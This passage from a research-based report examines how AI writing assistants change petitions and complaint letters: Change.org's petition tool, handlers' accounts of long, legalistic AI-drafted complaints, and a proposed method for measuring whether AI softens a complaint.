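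Across the four countries together, the share of petitions reaching ten signatures fell by only about two points, from 39% to 37%. The estimated effect was −5.33 points, which suggests that Australian petitions improved by perhaps three points that autumn. Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, which might have made people there more willing to sign petitions, though nobody has tested this. Corpus and colleagues repeated the analysis using a weighted mix of Australia, New Zealand and India as the comparison, instead of Australia alone, and again found lower outcomes with the tool. When they adjusted for who was posting and when, outcomes showed no clear change in either direction, so the safest reading is that the tool did not improve them.

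Ten signatures is a low threshold, but more than half of petitions never reach it, and higher thresholds gave similar results. Many petitions on the site are jokes or concern pop culture. Both outcomes were reliably worse with the tool among petitions on civic subjects such as the environment, planning and criminal justice, but did not reliably change in a narrower group about government and public safety.

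Corpus and colleagues also followed 4,611 people who posted two petitions at least six months apart. Among those who gained access to the AI tool between petitions, average length rose from 215 to 251 words, and the share who got a comment fell from 30% to 25%. The researchers say access was associated with worse results. But second petitions tended to do worse in every group, including among people who had the tool both times, and in the paper's model, results did not reliably fall further for those who gained it. People whose first petition had failed did no better with AI than without it. In contrast, Shin and colleagues thought AI helped people whose financial complaints would otherwise have done badly.

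### Why better writing did not win signatures

Fourteen graduate students rated 417 petitions from before and after the AI tool's launch without knowing the people or places involved. On a scale from 1 to 5, average writing quality rose from 2.73 to 3.43 and persuasiveness from 2.46 to 3.12. The persuasiveness questions asked about reasons and about the petition's potential to influence readers and decision-makers, but the ratings did not measure whether people would sign. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments with AI conversations that measured attitudes and petition signing separately.

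The number of people posting petitions stayed about where earlier trends predicted, so an influx of careless new writers did not lower the average. Corpus and colleagues suggest three other explanations, but their data could not distinguish between them.

One possible explanation is that the tool improved the style and not the substance. An organiser for the county clinic in Community Tool Box's example may type "stop the cuts to our clinic" and get three fluent paragraphs on access to healthcare, but the model won't have the fact that some patients would have to drive over 70 miles unless the organiser supplies it. Another possible explanation is that readers suspected the use of AI and trusted the petition less, as in Nakano and colleagues' study. Change.org did not tell readers about the tool in those eleven weeks, though some may have recognised the style.

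The best-supported explanation is that people who haven't written a petition themselves feel less attached to it and do less to promote it. Promotion matters because few people browse petition sites looking for something to sign. In *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions*, Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2013) tracked all 20,000 petitions sent to the UK government over 18 months. More than 99% missed the 10,000 signatures needed for an official response, and whether a petition would succeed was practically settled within 24 hours. An organiser who spent an evening on the text may message thirty friends that night, while one who spent two minutes on it may post a link and do nothing more.

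Petitions may also compete for a limited number of signers. If so, improving all of them cannot raise the average number of signatures, just as improving every complaint cannot raise the average result when handlers judge complaints against one another. A study of the whole platform would not detect any gain to a single organiser.

The ratings fit this idea. Before the launch, each extra point of persuasiveness was associated with 2.8 times the odds of a petition reaching ten signatures, compared with about 1.5 times afterwards. Good writing used to suggest that an organiser had put in effort and would probably put in more, but it became a much weaker sign of this once a tool could produce it from one sentence.

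### From "stop" to "implement"

Softer wording could be another reason for the poor results, and there is a hint of it in the titles. Before the tool, the most common verbs in titles were short ones such as "stop" and "let". Afterwards, "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent, with "implement" rising from under 1% of titles to between 4% and 5%. The rise came in October in the three countries that got the tool then and around December in Australia, so the tool very likely caused it.

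It is tempting to conclude that AI turned protests into proposals. Consider two invented titles for the clinic petition:

- "Stop the Cuts to Hill Street Clinic"
- "Implement Sustainable Funding for Community Healthcare"

The first is a demand that somebody stop doing something wrong. The second no longer mentions the cuts, the clinic or any suggestion of fault, so a health department that was closing the clinic could endorse it.

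But most of the old verbs stayed about as common as before, apart from a surge of "stop" in March 2023, during a viral campaign against an oil project. By the end of 2023, AI was writing over half of the petitions in the countries with the tool, so the tool must have been using "stop" too, unless people writing by hand suddenly began to use it far more. "Implement" seems to have joined the older verbs more than it replaced them, and it never appeared in more than about one title in twenty.

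A proposal can also demand more than a protest. "Implement a 20 mph Limit on Hill Street by September" gives a council a specific action and a deadline, while "Let Our Children Be Safe" gives it neither. Changing the verb weakens the petition only if the new title also drops the blame or makes the demand vaguer.

There are some signs that petitions became vaguer. Titles became slightly less concrete, falling from 3.63 to 3.50 on a measure of how far words refer to things people can perceive. The share of petitions that specified a decision-maker fell from 21% to 11%. Both are simple before-and-after comparisons, and a change to the site's form could explain the second. If the tool did contribute to that drop, it matters more than any choice of verb, because officials are free to ignore even a furious petition that isn't addressed to them.

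Corpus and colleagues ran the sentiment program VADER, which found more positive and less neutral wording in the later petitions. The typical share of negative wording stayed the same, but fewer petitions had much more or much less than that. The angriest petitions may have become calmer, or the petitions may only have become more alike. The study did not measure anger, blame or the strength of demands, and as with the student essays, added positive words don't show that a text has lost its accusation.

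### Whether anger wins signatures

If the tool did remove some anger, that may not have reduced the number of signatures. *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media* (Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.3 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 Change.org petitions. It scored the language of the posts, not of the petitions. The table shows the change associated with a typical increase (one standard deviation) in each kind of language.

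| Language in the posts | Likes | Reposts | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral outrage | +7% | +10% | No difference |
| Action towards a goal ("we act") | No reliable difference | −3% | +12% |
| Group identity ("we", "us") | No reliable difference | +3% | +10% |
| Care for others ("generous") | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | +16% |

Posts for more outraged petitions were shared more widely, which brought more signatures. But among petitions whose posts were shared equally widely, the more outraged ones had fewer signatures. An angry post may reach more people but persuade a smaller share of them to sign. These are correlations, and the issues that provoke outrage may differ from others in ways that also affect signing.

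A petition can lose its anger and keep the language that was associated with signatures. For example, "We can save this clinic if we act before the vote" contains an aim, a group and a deadline, but no anger. Removing "we" might do more damage than removing anger. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models removed many of the pronouns from essays, but nobody appears to have checked whether Change.org's tool does the same.

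Anger can still be useful to a movement. Leach and colleagues review a large body of research in which people join protests when they identify with a wronged group, feel angry about the injustice and believe that acting will help. That research concerns what supporters feel, which the petition itself doesn't have to express. A calm account of a patient's 70-mile drive may make readers angrier than a paragraph of insults.

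Moral language has a mixed record. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2019) analysed 45,377 Change.org petitions in *A Multi-Appeal Model of Persuasion for Online Petition Success* and found that positive emotion and informative content were associated with success, while heavy reasoning and moral judgement were associated with failure. According to Florida International University's FIU News, the least-signed quarter of petitions contained many more words such as "right" and "God" than the most-signed quarter. Counting such words is a crude measure of moral language, since "right" also appears in phrases like "right now".

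Kim, Jeong and colleagues studied petitions in Korean and English in *How Do Moral Emotions Shape Political Participation?*. According to *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* (2026), they found that language condemning other people fostered polarisation in both Korea and Britain. Polarisation need not reduce signatures, because a petition counts only the people who agree with it. It could still make a favourable decision harder to win if people annoyed by the petition also write to the council.

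Based on Chen and colleagues' results, the tool's more positive wording should have helped, but outcomes did not improve. Long, varied and complex petitions also used to do better, yet the tool produced more of them without improving outcomes. Findings about which human petitions succeed may therefore be a poor guide to what an assistant should write, because the wording of successful petitions may only have reflected how hard their organisers worked.

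### Moving strangers and moving a handler

The financial complaints that Shin and colleagues studied did better with AI, but the petitions did not. Part of the difference may come from the methods, because Corpus and colleagues compared countries instead of individual texts. ChatGPT also had more to work with in Shin and colleagues' experiments, where it edited finished complaints, while Change.org's tool often had only a sentence or two.

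A clear statement of the facts may be enough for a bank clerk, who has to read the complaint, can look up the account and has the power to refund the fee. But a stranger who sees a petition has to care about it first, because they can't check it, don't have to finish reading it and will get nothing for signing.

The invented sentence "The proposed closure would significantly reduce access to essential services for vulnerable residents" would work in a letter to the health department because it names a harm that officials are supposed to consider. On a petition page, it would be too general to catch a neighbour's attention, since it could come from many other campaigns.

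Sounding alike may hurt petitions more than complaint letters. Similar petitions compete for the same person's attention, and if they look mass-produced, that person may doubt that anyone cares much about them. A customer wrongly charged a $35 fee is still owed $35, even if another customer sends a nearly identical letter.

Another difference between a complaint and a petition is that the tenant has to put the warning about the council into the letter, whereas a petition's signatures convey much of the threat. A council leader who receives a polite request with 5,000 local names attached can work out the consequence of refusing. Mild wording towards the decision-maker may therefore do a petition little harm, provided the text still persuades people to sign. Chen and colleagues note that a petition has to persuade both its target and the public, and "implement" may suit the target but fail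 to move the public.

Most of the work on a complaint is over once the customer sends it, so an assistant that saves an hour of writing saves most of the effort. A petition's organiser still has to spend days finding signers. If writing the text makes organisers more determined to do that, those who use an assistant could try less hard and get fewer signatures.

### Letters to legislators

A legislator's office reads each letter, as a complaint handler would, but it also cares how many people are writing about the same thing. *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) used open letters that people in the United States had sent through Resistbot, a service that promises to help users write to their representatives in under two minutes. The letters in the experiment averaged 97 words. Many letters in the wider collection were near-duplicates,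 even though most people did not yet have AI writing tools.

Participants in the experiment answered the letters as a legislator's office might, some unaided and others with suggestions or complete drafts from GPT-3. Because the AI helped with the replies rather than the letters, the experiment provides no evidence on whether an AI-written letter is softer or less influential than one a person writes.

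It does show how a letter's individual content could get lost even if its wording stays strong. An office that receives 400 similar letters about a clinic can record 400 objections and send everyone the same reply. That is fine for a constituent who only wanted to be counted, but not for one who described a 70-mile drive to treatment and wanted somebody to deal with it. That constituent would do better to mention the drive in the first line, in words no other letter contains.

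## What councils, schools and surgeries report about AI-written complaints

Head teachers, doctors and council staff mostly report that complaints have become harsher, which suggests that AI assistants don't mainly soften them. They describe longer letters with many legal references and early threats to escalate. Many also say they can't work out what the writer wants, which weakens a complaint even if its tone is harsh.

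### Longer letters with more law in them

Schools have given some of the most detailed accounts. In the Tes article *Schools face ‘unsustainable’ rise in AI-generated complaints* (2025), Lawrence Foley, who runs a group of ten English schools, describes a 45-page letter, full of legal language, that a parent sent before a hearing on a pupil's permanent exclusion. He says his schools were getting five or six such letters a week.

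For *Did This Parent Hire a Lawyer?*, Prothero (2025) interviewed school leaders in the United States. Kenny Rodrequez, a superintendent near Kansas City, said that parents who would once have emailed about a bad grade now send a list of every law the district might have broken. A complaint that used to take 15 minutes to answer can now take three or four hours of staff time, plus the lawyers' time.

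Pulse's *Patients using AI to send legal letters to GP practices* quotes Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims and complaints. In June 2026 she described letters of up to 25 pages that threaten legal action and cite arguments that may not exist. Hospital complaints teams receive letters dozens of pages long, according to HSJ's *Trusts see surge in AI-generated complaints*.

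Some writers evidently don't check what they send. In Medical Protection's *Medics seeing surge in AI-generated complaints, says indemnity body*, the organisation's medical director says some letters still contain the chatbot's advice to the user. Stein (2026) reports in *Hi, how can I help?* that complaints and enquiries to Lewisham council in London have included stray references to "Federal Criminals".

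Foley also told Tes that parents seem to put a school's reply into a chatbot within 24 hours and ask how to take the complaint to the next stage. He increasingly sees parents go straight to the schools inspectorate or the teaching regulator, and the government then writes to the school for reassurance.

### How a polite letter can be harsher

None of this requires an angry tone. Suppose that the tenant with the broken boiler gives a chatbot no draft and types only "write a formal complaint to my landlord about my broken boiler". This invented letter is the kind of thing that might come back:

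> I am writing to raise a formal complaint about your failure to maintain the heating, in breach of section 11 of the Landlord and Tenant Act 1985. Your conduct may also constitute harassment and unlawful discrimination. I would be grateful for a full written response within seven days, failing which I reserve the right to refer this matter to the council, the Housing Ombudsman and the courts.

The table compares it with the tenant's own letter and with the polite rewrite of that letter.

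| Part | Tenant's own letter | Polite rewrite | Letter drafted from one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts alleged | 23 days; two promises | 23 days; two visits "discussed" | No dates or promises |
| Blame | Two broken promises | Almost none | Three breaches of the law |
| Demand | Repair the boiler | "Attention" | A written response |
| Deadline | Friday | None | Seven days |
| Threatened consequence | The council | None | The council, an ombudsman and the courts |
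| Expressed emotion | "Fed up" | "Concern" | None |

The drafted letter is as courteous as the rewrite and far more severe than the original. It is also weaker, because it leaves out the 23 days and the broken promises, which are the tenant's best evidence, and asks for a reply instead of a repair. The landlord could reply within the week, deny everything and leave the boiler unrepaired.

Some of the forceful language added to the letter is also empty. Nothing that has happened to the tenant suggests discrimination, and the Housing Ombudsman mainly deals with social housing. A private landlord who knows this may start to doubt the rest of the letter.

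Handlers complain of this mixture. Townley told Pulse that practices receive seven pages of "word soup" and then have to ring the patient to ask what the complaint is. The law firm CMS writes in *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints* that staff can spend a disproportionate amount of time trying to find out what remedy the complainant wants.

Croydon Council's *Using AI to help you with your complaint* describes some residents who did not understand the council's answer because their genuine concerns "got lost" in the AI-assisted version. The council had presumably answered the points in their letters, which were no longer the residents' own. Croydon also warns that AI can hide a person's vulnerability, much as Priest warned about signs of distress in complaints to financial firms.

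Extra allegations can make a dispute harder to settle. CMS argues that a letter with many accusations and legal threats puts the recipient on the defensive before anyone has tried to resolve the problem informally. *AI in the courtroom*, an article by Browne Jacobson, a law firm that defends schools and councils, describes a claimant without a lawyer who used AI to calculate their losses. The total was more than £150,000, with no evidence to support it, and the two sides were then too far apart to settle. The claimant won less than a tenth of that sum, and both sides spent far more on the case than an early settlement would have cost them.

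### Drafting adds what rewriting removes

The handlers' accounts and the experiments in which models made human texts more neutral probably describe different uses of AI, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other. Most of those experiments gave the model a finished text, which it could tone down. A model that drafts a complaint from a line or two has no angry wording to soften, and it can easily fill the letter with general points of law. Rodrequez explained the long lists of violations this way, saying that the AI does not know the details of the case because the parent never supplied them.

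Whether a chatbot softens a letter also depends on the request. A chatbot that follows instructions will soften an angry email if asked to calm it down, but a parent who pastes in a school's reply and asks what to do next wants a more forceful letter, so the chatbot will escalate the complaint.

The clearest case of softening in these accounts is a school's reply to a complaint. Pierre Orbe, a New York principal, told Prothero about a legalistic email attacking his school's new phone policy. He spent about two weeks on a reply that covered every issue, then asked an AI tool to soften its tone. Schools may therefore use AI to soften their replies to harsh AI-written complaints, so that neither side writes in the tone it would have used alone.

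Complaint handlers never see the writer's draft or prompt, so they can't tell whether AI softened a furious letter or made a mild one firmer, or say how common either is.

### When a formal letter costs no effort

A complaint can also lose force when other people's complaints get stronger. A long, formal letter used to take an evening to write, so the handler could infer that the writer cared a good deal and would probably persist. Townley says that length no longer reflects the severity of a complaint, because a very simple one can now fill five or six pages.

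A hypothetical example shows how much information this could destroy. Suppose 100 parents are unhappy with a school and ten of them have a serious grievance.

| | Serious grievance (10 parents) | Minor grievance (90 parents) | Chance that a long letter is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long letters written by hand | 8 | 9 | 8 in 17 (47%) |
| Long letters written with AI | 9 | 45 | 9 in 54 (17%) |

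A parent with a serious grievance might send the same letter whether or not other parents use AI, but if they do, a busy head teacher has much less reason to read it first. Parents who would have written their letters without AI lose most, because the effort no longer distinguishes them from anyone else. Similarly, persuasive writing became a less reliable sign of a strong petition on Change.org.

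The effort put into a complaint letter was never a fair measure of how badly the writer had been treated. A solicitor with a free evening could write an impressive letter about a small matter, while a parent who worked nights and had little English might send two lines about bullying. If handlers stop treating length as a sign of seriousness, they may take the parent's complaint more seriously.

### Do handlers discount these letters?

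There are some signs that handlers discount AI-written complaints, mostly in the advice they receive. Browne Jacobson tells schools and councils not to overestimate a claim's strength because of its volume. CMS says that organisations often don't have to answer every point in a long submission and can concentrate on the main ones. Consulting Room, a website for private clinics, lists phrases that suggest a patient used AI, such as "failure of informed consent". It tells clinics that invented details in such complaints can become a powerful part of their defence.

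This advice is to discount padding and errors, which is sensible whoever wrote the letter. It becomes a problem for complainants if the handler also treats polished prose as a reason to doubt the facts. Readers in Nakano and colleagues' experiment trusted writers less after learning that AI had been involved, but none of these articles shows a handler refusing a remedy for that reason.

So far, many of these letters seem to get more attention than a handwritten complaint would. Rodrequez is more likely to send one to a lawyer. Katie Law, a principal in Wyoming, at first thought a parent had hired a lawyer. Andrew Manna, a lawyer for schools, told Prothero schools must process an AI-written complaint like any other.

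Giving a complaint more attention doesn't always lead to a better result for the sender. After two weeks of work and several consultations, Orbe gave the same answer he would have given to an ordinary complaint. He also offered a meeting, but the sender never replied. Shin and colleagues did find that AI-assisted complaints to US financial firms won relief more often, but a bank can refund a fee much more easily than a school can drop its phone policy for one family.

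The clearest disadvantage for complainants is delay. Croydon Council says it considers all complaints equally on merit, but if it needs more time to understand an AI-assisted one, it does not start the formal procedure or its deadlines until it understands the complaint. It may also ask for a different version, or write a short statement of the complaint for the resident to approve. A tenant who sends an AI-assisted letter could therefore wait longer for an answer than one who writes a few plain sentences, even if the letter sets a seven-day deadline.

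Effort matters in replies too. The MDU, another organisation that defends doctors, warns them that patients may find AI-written responses to complaints insincere. A patient who wants an apology may care more about sincerity than about whether every sentence is correct.

### What officials tell complainants

Public bodies have begun to publish advice on complaints, most of it to write shorter letters in the complainant's own words. Pye (2026), in *‘Please complain in your own words’ rather than relying on AI*, reports on guidance that began with family doctors in Gloucestershire and that doctors' committees elsewhere have adapted. The doctors accept that ChatGPT can help patients organise their thoughts, but warn that it may add untrue details or laws that don't apply. The practice then has to ring the patient to check, which delays its answer.

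Croydon allows residents to use AI but asks them to check the letter for accuracy and focus on what happened and how it affected them. It also offers prompts for them to use. Pulse reports that England's health service ombudsman has published prompts too. In a guide produced with the Department for Education, the parents' charity Parentkind urges parents to be clear and relevant and to use AI "with caution", according to CMS.

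Brennan (2026) reports in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* that Ireland's data protection commissioners ask for "something short and to the point". *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (Office of the Ombudsman, 2026) contains similar advice from New Zealand, where investigators say AI-assisted complaints can stress insignificant details.

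Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) offers public bodies website text warning people about errors and needless complexity in AI-generated requests. The guidance covers only freedom of information (FOI) requests, in which people ask for documents, so it doesn't address complaints. Eichler (2026), in *ICO issues guidance on AI-generated FOI requests*, notes that the regulator wants authorities to treat requests consistently however people write them.

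This advice suits the people who give it, since short complaints take less time to answer. But it doesn't require complainants to drop their demands or deadlines. In the tenant's own 44-word letter about the boiler, which follows nearly all of the advice, the tenant still accuses the landlord, sets a date and mentions the council. An assistant could help by cutting a long draft to that length, as long as it removed padding and kept the deadline.

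The report that Townley helped to launch recommends an online complaints system with a word limit, and the chair of the British Medical Association's GP committee supported the idea. A limit would stop the 25-page letters, but it would also leave no room for complaints that really are complicated. It could also push people towards AI, because fitting six months of poor treatment into 200 words is hard.

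### Are there more complaints?

Many recipients say AI has increased the number of complaints as well as their length. Totals have certainly risen in several places. For *Generative complaints*, Martin Rosenbaum used freedom of information requests to obtain three years of monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies, including the ombudsmen for housing, pensions and financial services, and found a broad upward trend. Bone (2026), in *‘Sharp increase’ in AI-generated complaints as fitness to practise concerns rise*, reports that Britain's pharmacy regulator received 9,928 concerns in 2025–26, about a third more than the year before.

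Rosenbaum thinks it would be surprising if AI had played no part, but calls the evidence circumstantial and anecdotal. Totals can also jump for other reasons. In his figures, complaints to the Pensions Ombudsman surged in 2023 when its online form came back after a period out of service.

Rising complaints also have other possible explanations. The Property Ombudsman's complaints rose by more than 50% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, which Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, attributes to housing reform and greater awareness of rights as well as to AI. In another Pulse article, a practice manager links a spike in complaints to the health secretary's remark that patients should be able to contact a doctor as easily as they order a pizza. At Anthem Schools Trust, which runs 16 English schools, total complaints did not rise, even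 though the share that staff thought AI had written rose significantly.

Chen (2026) argues in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* that AI-assisted filing caused a fivefold increase in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. If AI had caused all of that growth, four in five complaints would not exist without it, but an American study that Rosenbaum cites found signs of AI in only 18% of complaints to the Bureau. That share has probably grown since, but a rising total can't show that AI is responsible. The vast majority of the Bureau's complaints concern credit reports, so anything that changes how people dispute those would also change the total.

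*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to collect such reports. The researchers used language models to search for public services in 12 countries that AI might be straining, then checked the results by hand. From 2,288 candidates, they kept 84 cases in which officials or a reputable outside source had publicly linked a change in demand to AI. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of these cases and more numerous in 60%. Officials themselves made the link to AI in 69%.

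These percentages describe the cases that Schmitz and colleagues found, not public services in general. Only ten of the 84 cases were in their category for regulatory complaints and reporting, and many others involved courts, benefits or requests for information. Only 25 had figures for volume over time, and in some of those the rise began before ChatGPT came out. The researchers therefore make no claim about how much of the increase AI caused. The collection also includes cases from outside Britain, such as German social courts where some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages, so a British newspaper panic is unlikely to fully explain the reports.

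### What recipients can and cannot see

Recipients know how long they spend on a letter, so their accounts of that should be taken seriously, but they are less reliable on why people complain. Foley would like parents to finish a school's own procedure before they can go to a regulator, and a head teachers' union told Tes that AI makes reform of the complaints system more urgent. Law firms sell advice on the problem. All three may be right, but each benefits if the public thinks there are too many complaints.

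Complaint handlers also have to guess who used AI. *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) describes a Welsh council's report that refers only to an increase in its "likely" use. Staff usually judge by length, bullet points, formal language and misplaced legal references. Browne Jacobson includes a 300-page court claim as fitting the pattern, although nobody has established that AI wrote it. If handlers identify AI use by legalistic language, they will naturally conclude that AI makes complaints legalistic.

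Councils, schools and surgeries would rarely notice that AI had softened a letter. Suppose AI helps with 100 complaints, making 30 harsher and 70 milder. A handler might spot AI in 24 of the harsh ones, because they cite statutes, but in only six of the mild ones, which look like ordinary polite letters. Harsh letters would then make up 80% of the AI-assisted complaints the handler recognises, even though AI softened most of the 100. Schmitz and colleagues describe a related problem with forms, where AI-assisted answers in short boxes may look the same as anyone else's.

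Reports from councils, schools and surgeries are good evidence that some AI-written complaints are harsher than those handlers used to receive. Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*, reports that Newport council in Wales expects the "wave" of AI-assisted emails to keep growing, so harsh letters are not rare. But we can't work out from these accounts what share of complaints AI softens.

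### People who would not have complained before

Townley and Medical Protection's medical director both say AI seems to lower the threshold for complaining, and the medical director adds that it seems to encourage complaints in the heat of the moment. Both mean this as a warning, but some of the complaints people never sent before AI were justified. Croydon acknowledges that residents worry they won't be understood or taken seriously if they use their own words. With a chatbot, such a person can find out which organisation to write to and get a first draft at any hour, without being made to feel foolish.

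The president of the Royal College of General Practitioners told Pulse that AI may make it easier for some patients to raise concerns, and New Zealand's ombudsman says it can improve access for people who struggle to express their concerns. Rosenbaum notes American evidence that AI may be especially useful to people less proficient in English. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), by the British civic technology charity mySociety, argues that AI can make submissions sharper and more complete, but also longer and less accurate, and that public bodies should design their systems to encourage sharper, more complete submissions.

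CMS describes AI as creating an uneven playing field in the complainant's favour, because a parent can produce pages in minutes while the school still has to investigate properly. That burden is real, but schools had the advantage before, when they had lawyers and parents had a search engine. Law told Prothero that it was disheartening to realise that a parent had worked out how to give complaints "more footing", though the parent presumably found it encouraging.

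Who keeps this benefit will depend on how public bodies respond. In 14 of the 84 cases, governments had made submitting something harder, for example by restricting access. Schmitz and colleagues warn that fees and similar obstacles mainly deter poorer and more vulnerable people, and may do little about long letters. A fee would be more likely to deter the tenant who has already spent £90 on heaters than a determined litigant with 300 pages.

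For someone who would otherwise have sent nothing, even a mild letter makes a stronger complaint than silence. It may still be milder than what they wanted to say, but the person handling the complaint cannot tell from the letter whether it is.

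## How the effect on complaints could be measured

A complaint handler sees only the final letter, but a researcher who also has the writer's draft can check whether the letter became milder. The researcher would need to score both texts for the parts that make a complaint forceful, find out how the writer would have revised the draft without AI, and test how people who decide complaints respond to each version. No published study appears to have done all three.

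### The closest existing study

Priest comes closest to measuring this effect. Priest tested how AI systems decided rewritten complaints to US financial firms, and also had a model called Jev score the rewrites on 19 properties, each with a low, medium and high level. Several are parts of a complaint's force, including confidence, rudeness, emotional intensity, demandingness, how clearly the writer alleges a bank error, and whether the writer asks for money. None covers a deadline or a threatened consequence, so a rewrite that deleted "by Friday or I'm closing my account" might get almost the same scores as the original.

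The results suggest that tone and substance can change separately. Among versions of the same complaint, the 36 writing styles explained 37% of the variation in politeness, but at most 2.3% of the variation in any property of content, such as the alleged error.

Priest also had a model write calm, plain versions of the complaints. In these, formality rose by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 and emotion fell by 0.14. Across complaints, the content scores before and after had correlations of 0.99 to 1.00. But this shows only that the complaints with the strongest demands still had the strongest demands. The correlation would be perfect even if every demand had lost 0.2 points.

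Two other models checked samples of the calm versions against the originals for changes in certainty, responsibility and requested relief, among other things. At least one model found a change that could affect the remedy in 6.5% of the calm versions, and both did in 0.2%.

The main gap on softening is that the calm versions were rewrites of text a model had already rewritten, so the change in emotion is between two AI versions. Nobody revised the complaints by hand for comparison. Also, few tenants would think to tell an assistant to preserve the strength of every claim, as Priest did.

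*Complaining as a face-threatening act* analyses the language of complaints that ChatGPT wrote from scratch. They generally followed a three-part structure that opens with a "buffer" to prepare the reader for the criticism. Because there were no human drafts to compare them with, these complaints can't show whether ChatGPT softens what a person has written.

### A proposed way to score the wording

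The design proposed here combines existing tools, and nobody has carried it out. It first scores five parts of each letter separately. *Automatically Identifying Complaints in Social Media* (2019) notes that a complaint addressed to the responsible party usually asks for a correction or repair, and that complaints often come with warnings or threats. An edit can remove the warning or threat while leaving the request in place.

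| Part | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | No failure mentioned | A failure, but nobody responsible | The reader is responsible | The reader did something wrong, such as breaking a promise |
| Demand | None | Vague ("attention") | Specific but optional ("could you repair") | Specific and required ("please repair", "you must repair") |
| Deadline | None, or left to the reader | "Soon" | Approximate ("this month") | A date or number of days |
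| Consequence | None | Hinted at ("further steps") | A named step that might follow | A named step that will follow |
| Emotion | None | Mild ("concern") | Clear ("fed up") | Intense, or insulting |

The tenant's letter about the boiler scores 2 for emotion and 3 for everything else. The polite rewrite scores 1 for blame, demand and emotion, and 0 for deadline and consequence. At least two people should score every letter without knowing who or what wrote it, and a separate checklist should record which facts each rewrite keeps.

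A complaint can score well without asking for what the writer wants. The letter that a chatbot drafted from one line would score well on most parts because it alleged three breaches of the law and set a seven-day limit, but it asked for a reply instead of a repair. Participants should therefore write down beforehand what they want done, by when, and what they will do if it isn't done. Raters can then check the letter against this record. When a model drafts from notes, so that there is no earlier draft to compare with the letter, raters can use the record instead.

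### What existing instruments would miss

The most detailed tool for measuring demands is the nine-level scale of request directness that the linguists Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper used in *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics* (1989). Its levels are shown here with invented examples.

| Level | Type of request | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Command | "Repair the boiler." |
| 2 | Stated request | "I am asking you to repair the boiler." |
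| 3 | Hedged request | "I would like to ask you to repair the boiler." |
| 4 | Obligation | "You have to repair the boiler." |
| 5 | Wish | "I want you to repair the boiler." |
| 6 | Suggestion | "How about repairing the boiler?" |
| 7 | Question about ability or willingness | "Could you repair the boiler?" |
| 8 | Strong hint | "The boiler is still broken." |
| 9 | Mild hint | "It has been a cold month." |

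The directness scale would detect a command that had become a question, but not a change in what the writer asks for. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) draws on the philosopher John Searle's distinction between the content of a request and how strongly someone makes it. "Give this matter your attention" is as direct as "Repair the boiler", though it asks for far less. The scale also doesn't measure blame, deadlines or consequences.

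*A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors* (2013) describes the Stanford politeness classifier, which was trained on requests that people had rated for politeness and performed almost as well as people did. The classifier could help detect added negative politeness. But a politeness score would not reveal whether an assistant had deleted the second sentence from a courteous ultimatum such as "Please repair the boiler by Friday. If it is still broken then, I will contact the council."

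Mali Jin and Nikolaos Aletras built the severity model in *Modeling the Severity of Complaints in Social Media* from 1,235 complaints on Twitter. The best version classified about 60% of complaints correctly, but only 32.9% of accusations, and it labelled nearly as many accusations as disapproval. People also found accusations hard to label. Softening often turns an accusation into disapproval, so the model is least reliable on the distinction that matters most for measuring it. The model also processes only the first 50 tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) of a text, so it would cut off even the tenant's short letter just before the word "council".

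Scoring one sentence at a time would avoid that cut-off, but the categories would still describe types of complaint, not degrees of anger. *Analyzing the Intensity of Complaints on Social Media* (Fang, Zong and colleagues, 2022) measured intensity directly with *best-worst scaling*, in which people see a few texts at a time and pick the most and least intense. If a letter appears in eight sets, and people call it the most intense five times and the least intense once, its score is (5 − 1) ÷ 8, or 0.5. Comparing letters is often easier than deciding whether one deserves a 6 or a 7. Fang and colleagues collected such scores for 3,103 complaints on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and trained programs to predict them. The best program had a mean squared error of 0.11, or a typical error of about 0.33, which is large if the scores run from −1 to 1, as best-worst scores usually do. A single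 intensity score would also hide which part of the letter had changed.

*Using complaints from obstetric care for improving women’s birth experiences* applied the Healthcare Complaints Analysis Tool to Danish complaint letters. The tool's "severity" score rates how risky the reported problem was rather than how strongly the letter is worded. A furious letter and a meek one about the same medication error should get the same score, so the tool could help check whether a rewrite preserved the facts.

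Language models could score thousands of letters cheaply, but their scores need to be checked against people's. In *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models*, Koh, Wong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 turbo, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet use a version of the same tool to classify 1,816 complaints from clinics in Singapore. The models agreed fairly well with trained coders on the broad subject of a complaint (about 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but poorly on its severity (0.20 to 0.24). These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

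One useful check would be to delete the deadline from 100 letters and count how many deletions the scorer detects. Priest ran a similar test on the fact-checking models, which caught 98–99% of the planted changes. But the models' agreement about which ordinary rewrites contained an important change was only 0.16 on the same kind of scale. A scorer that detects a missing deadline could still miss a rewrite that changes a promise to a discussion.

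### What the writer would have changed anyway

A fair test would compare two revisions of the same draft, one by the writer and one by the model, because people soften their own drafts too. A tenant who rereads an angry letter later may delete the harshest sentence, so if an assistant deletes the same sentence, that change shouldn't be counted as the assistant's effect.

If f is the score for one part of a letter, the model lowers it by f(draft) − f(AI revision), and the writer lowers it by f(draft) − f(human revision). Subtracting the second from the first cancels the draft:

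model's own contribution = f(human revision) − f(AI revision)

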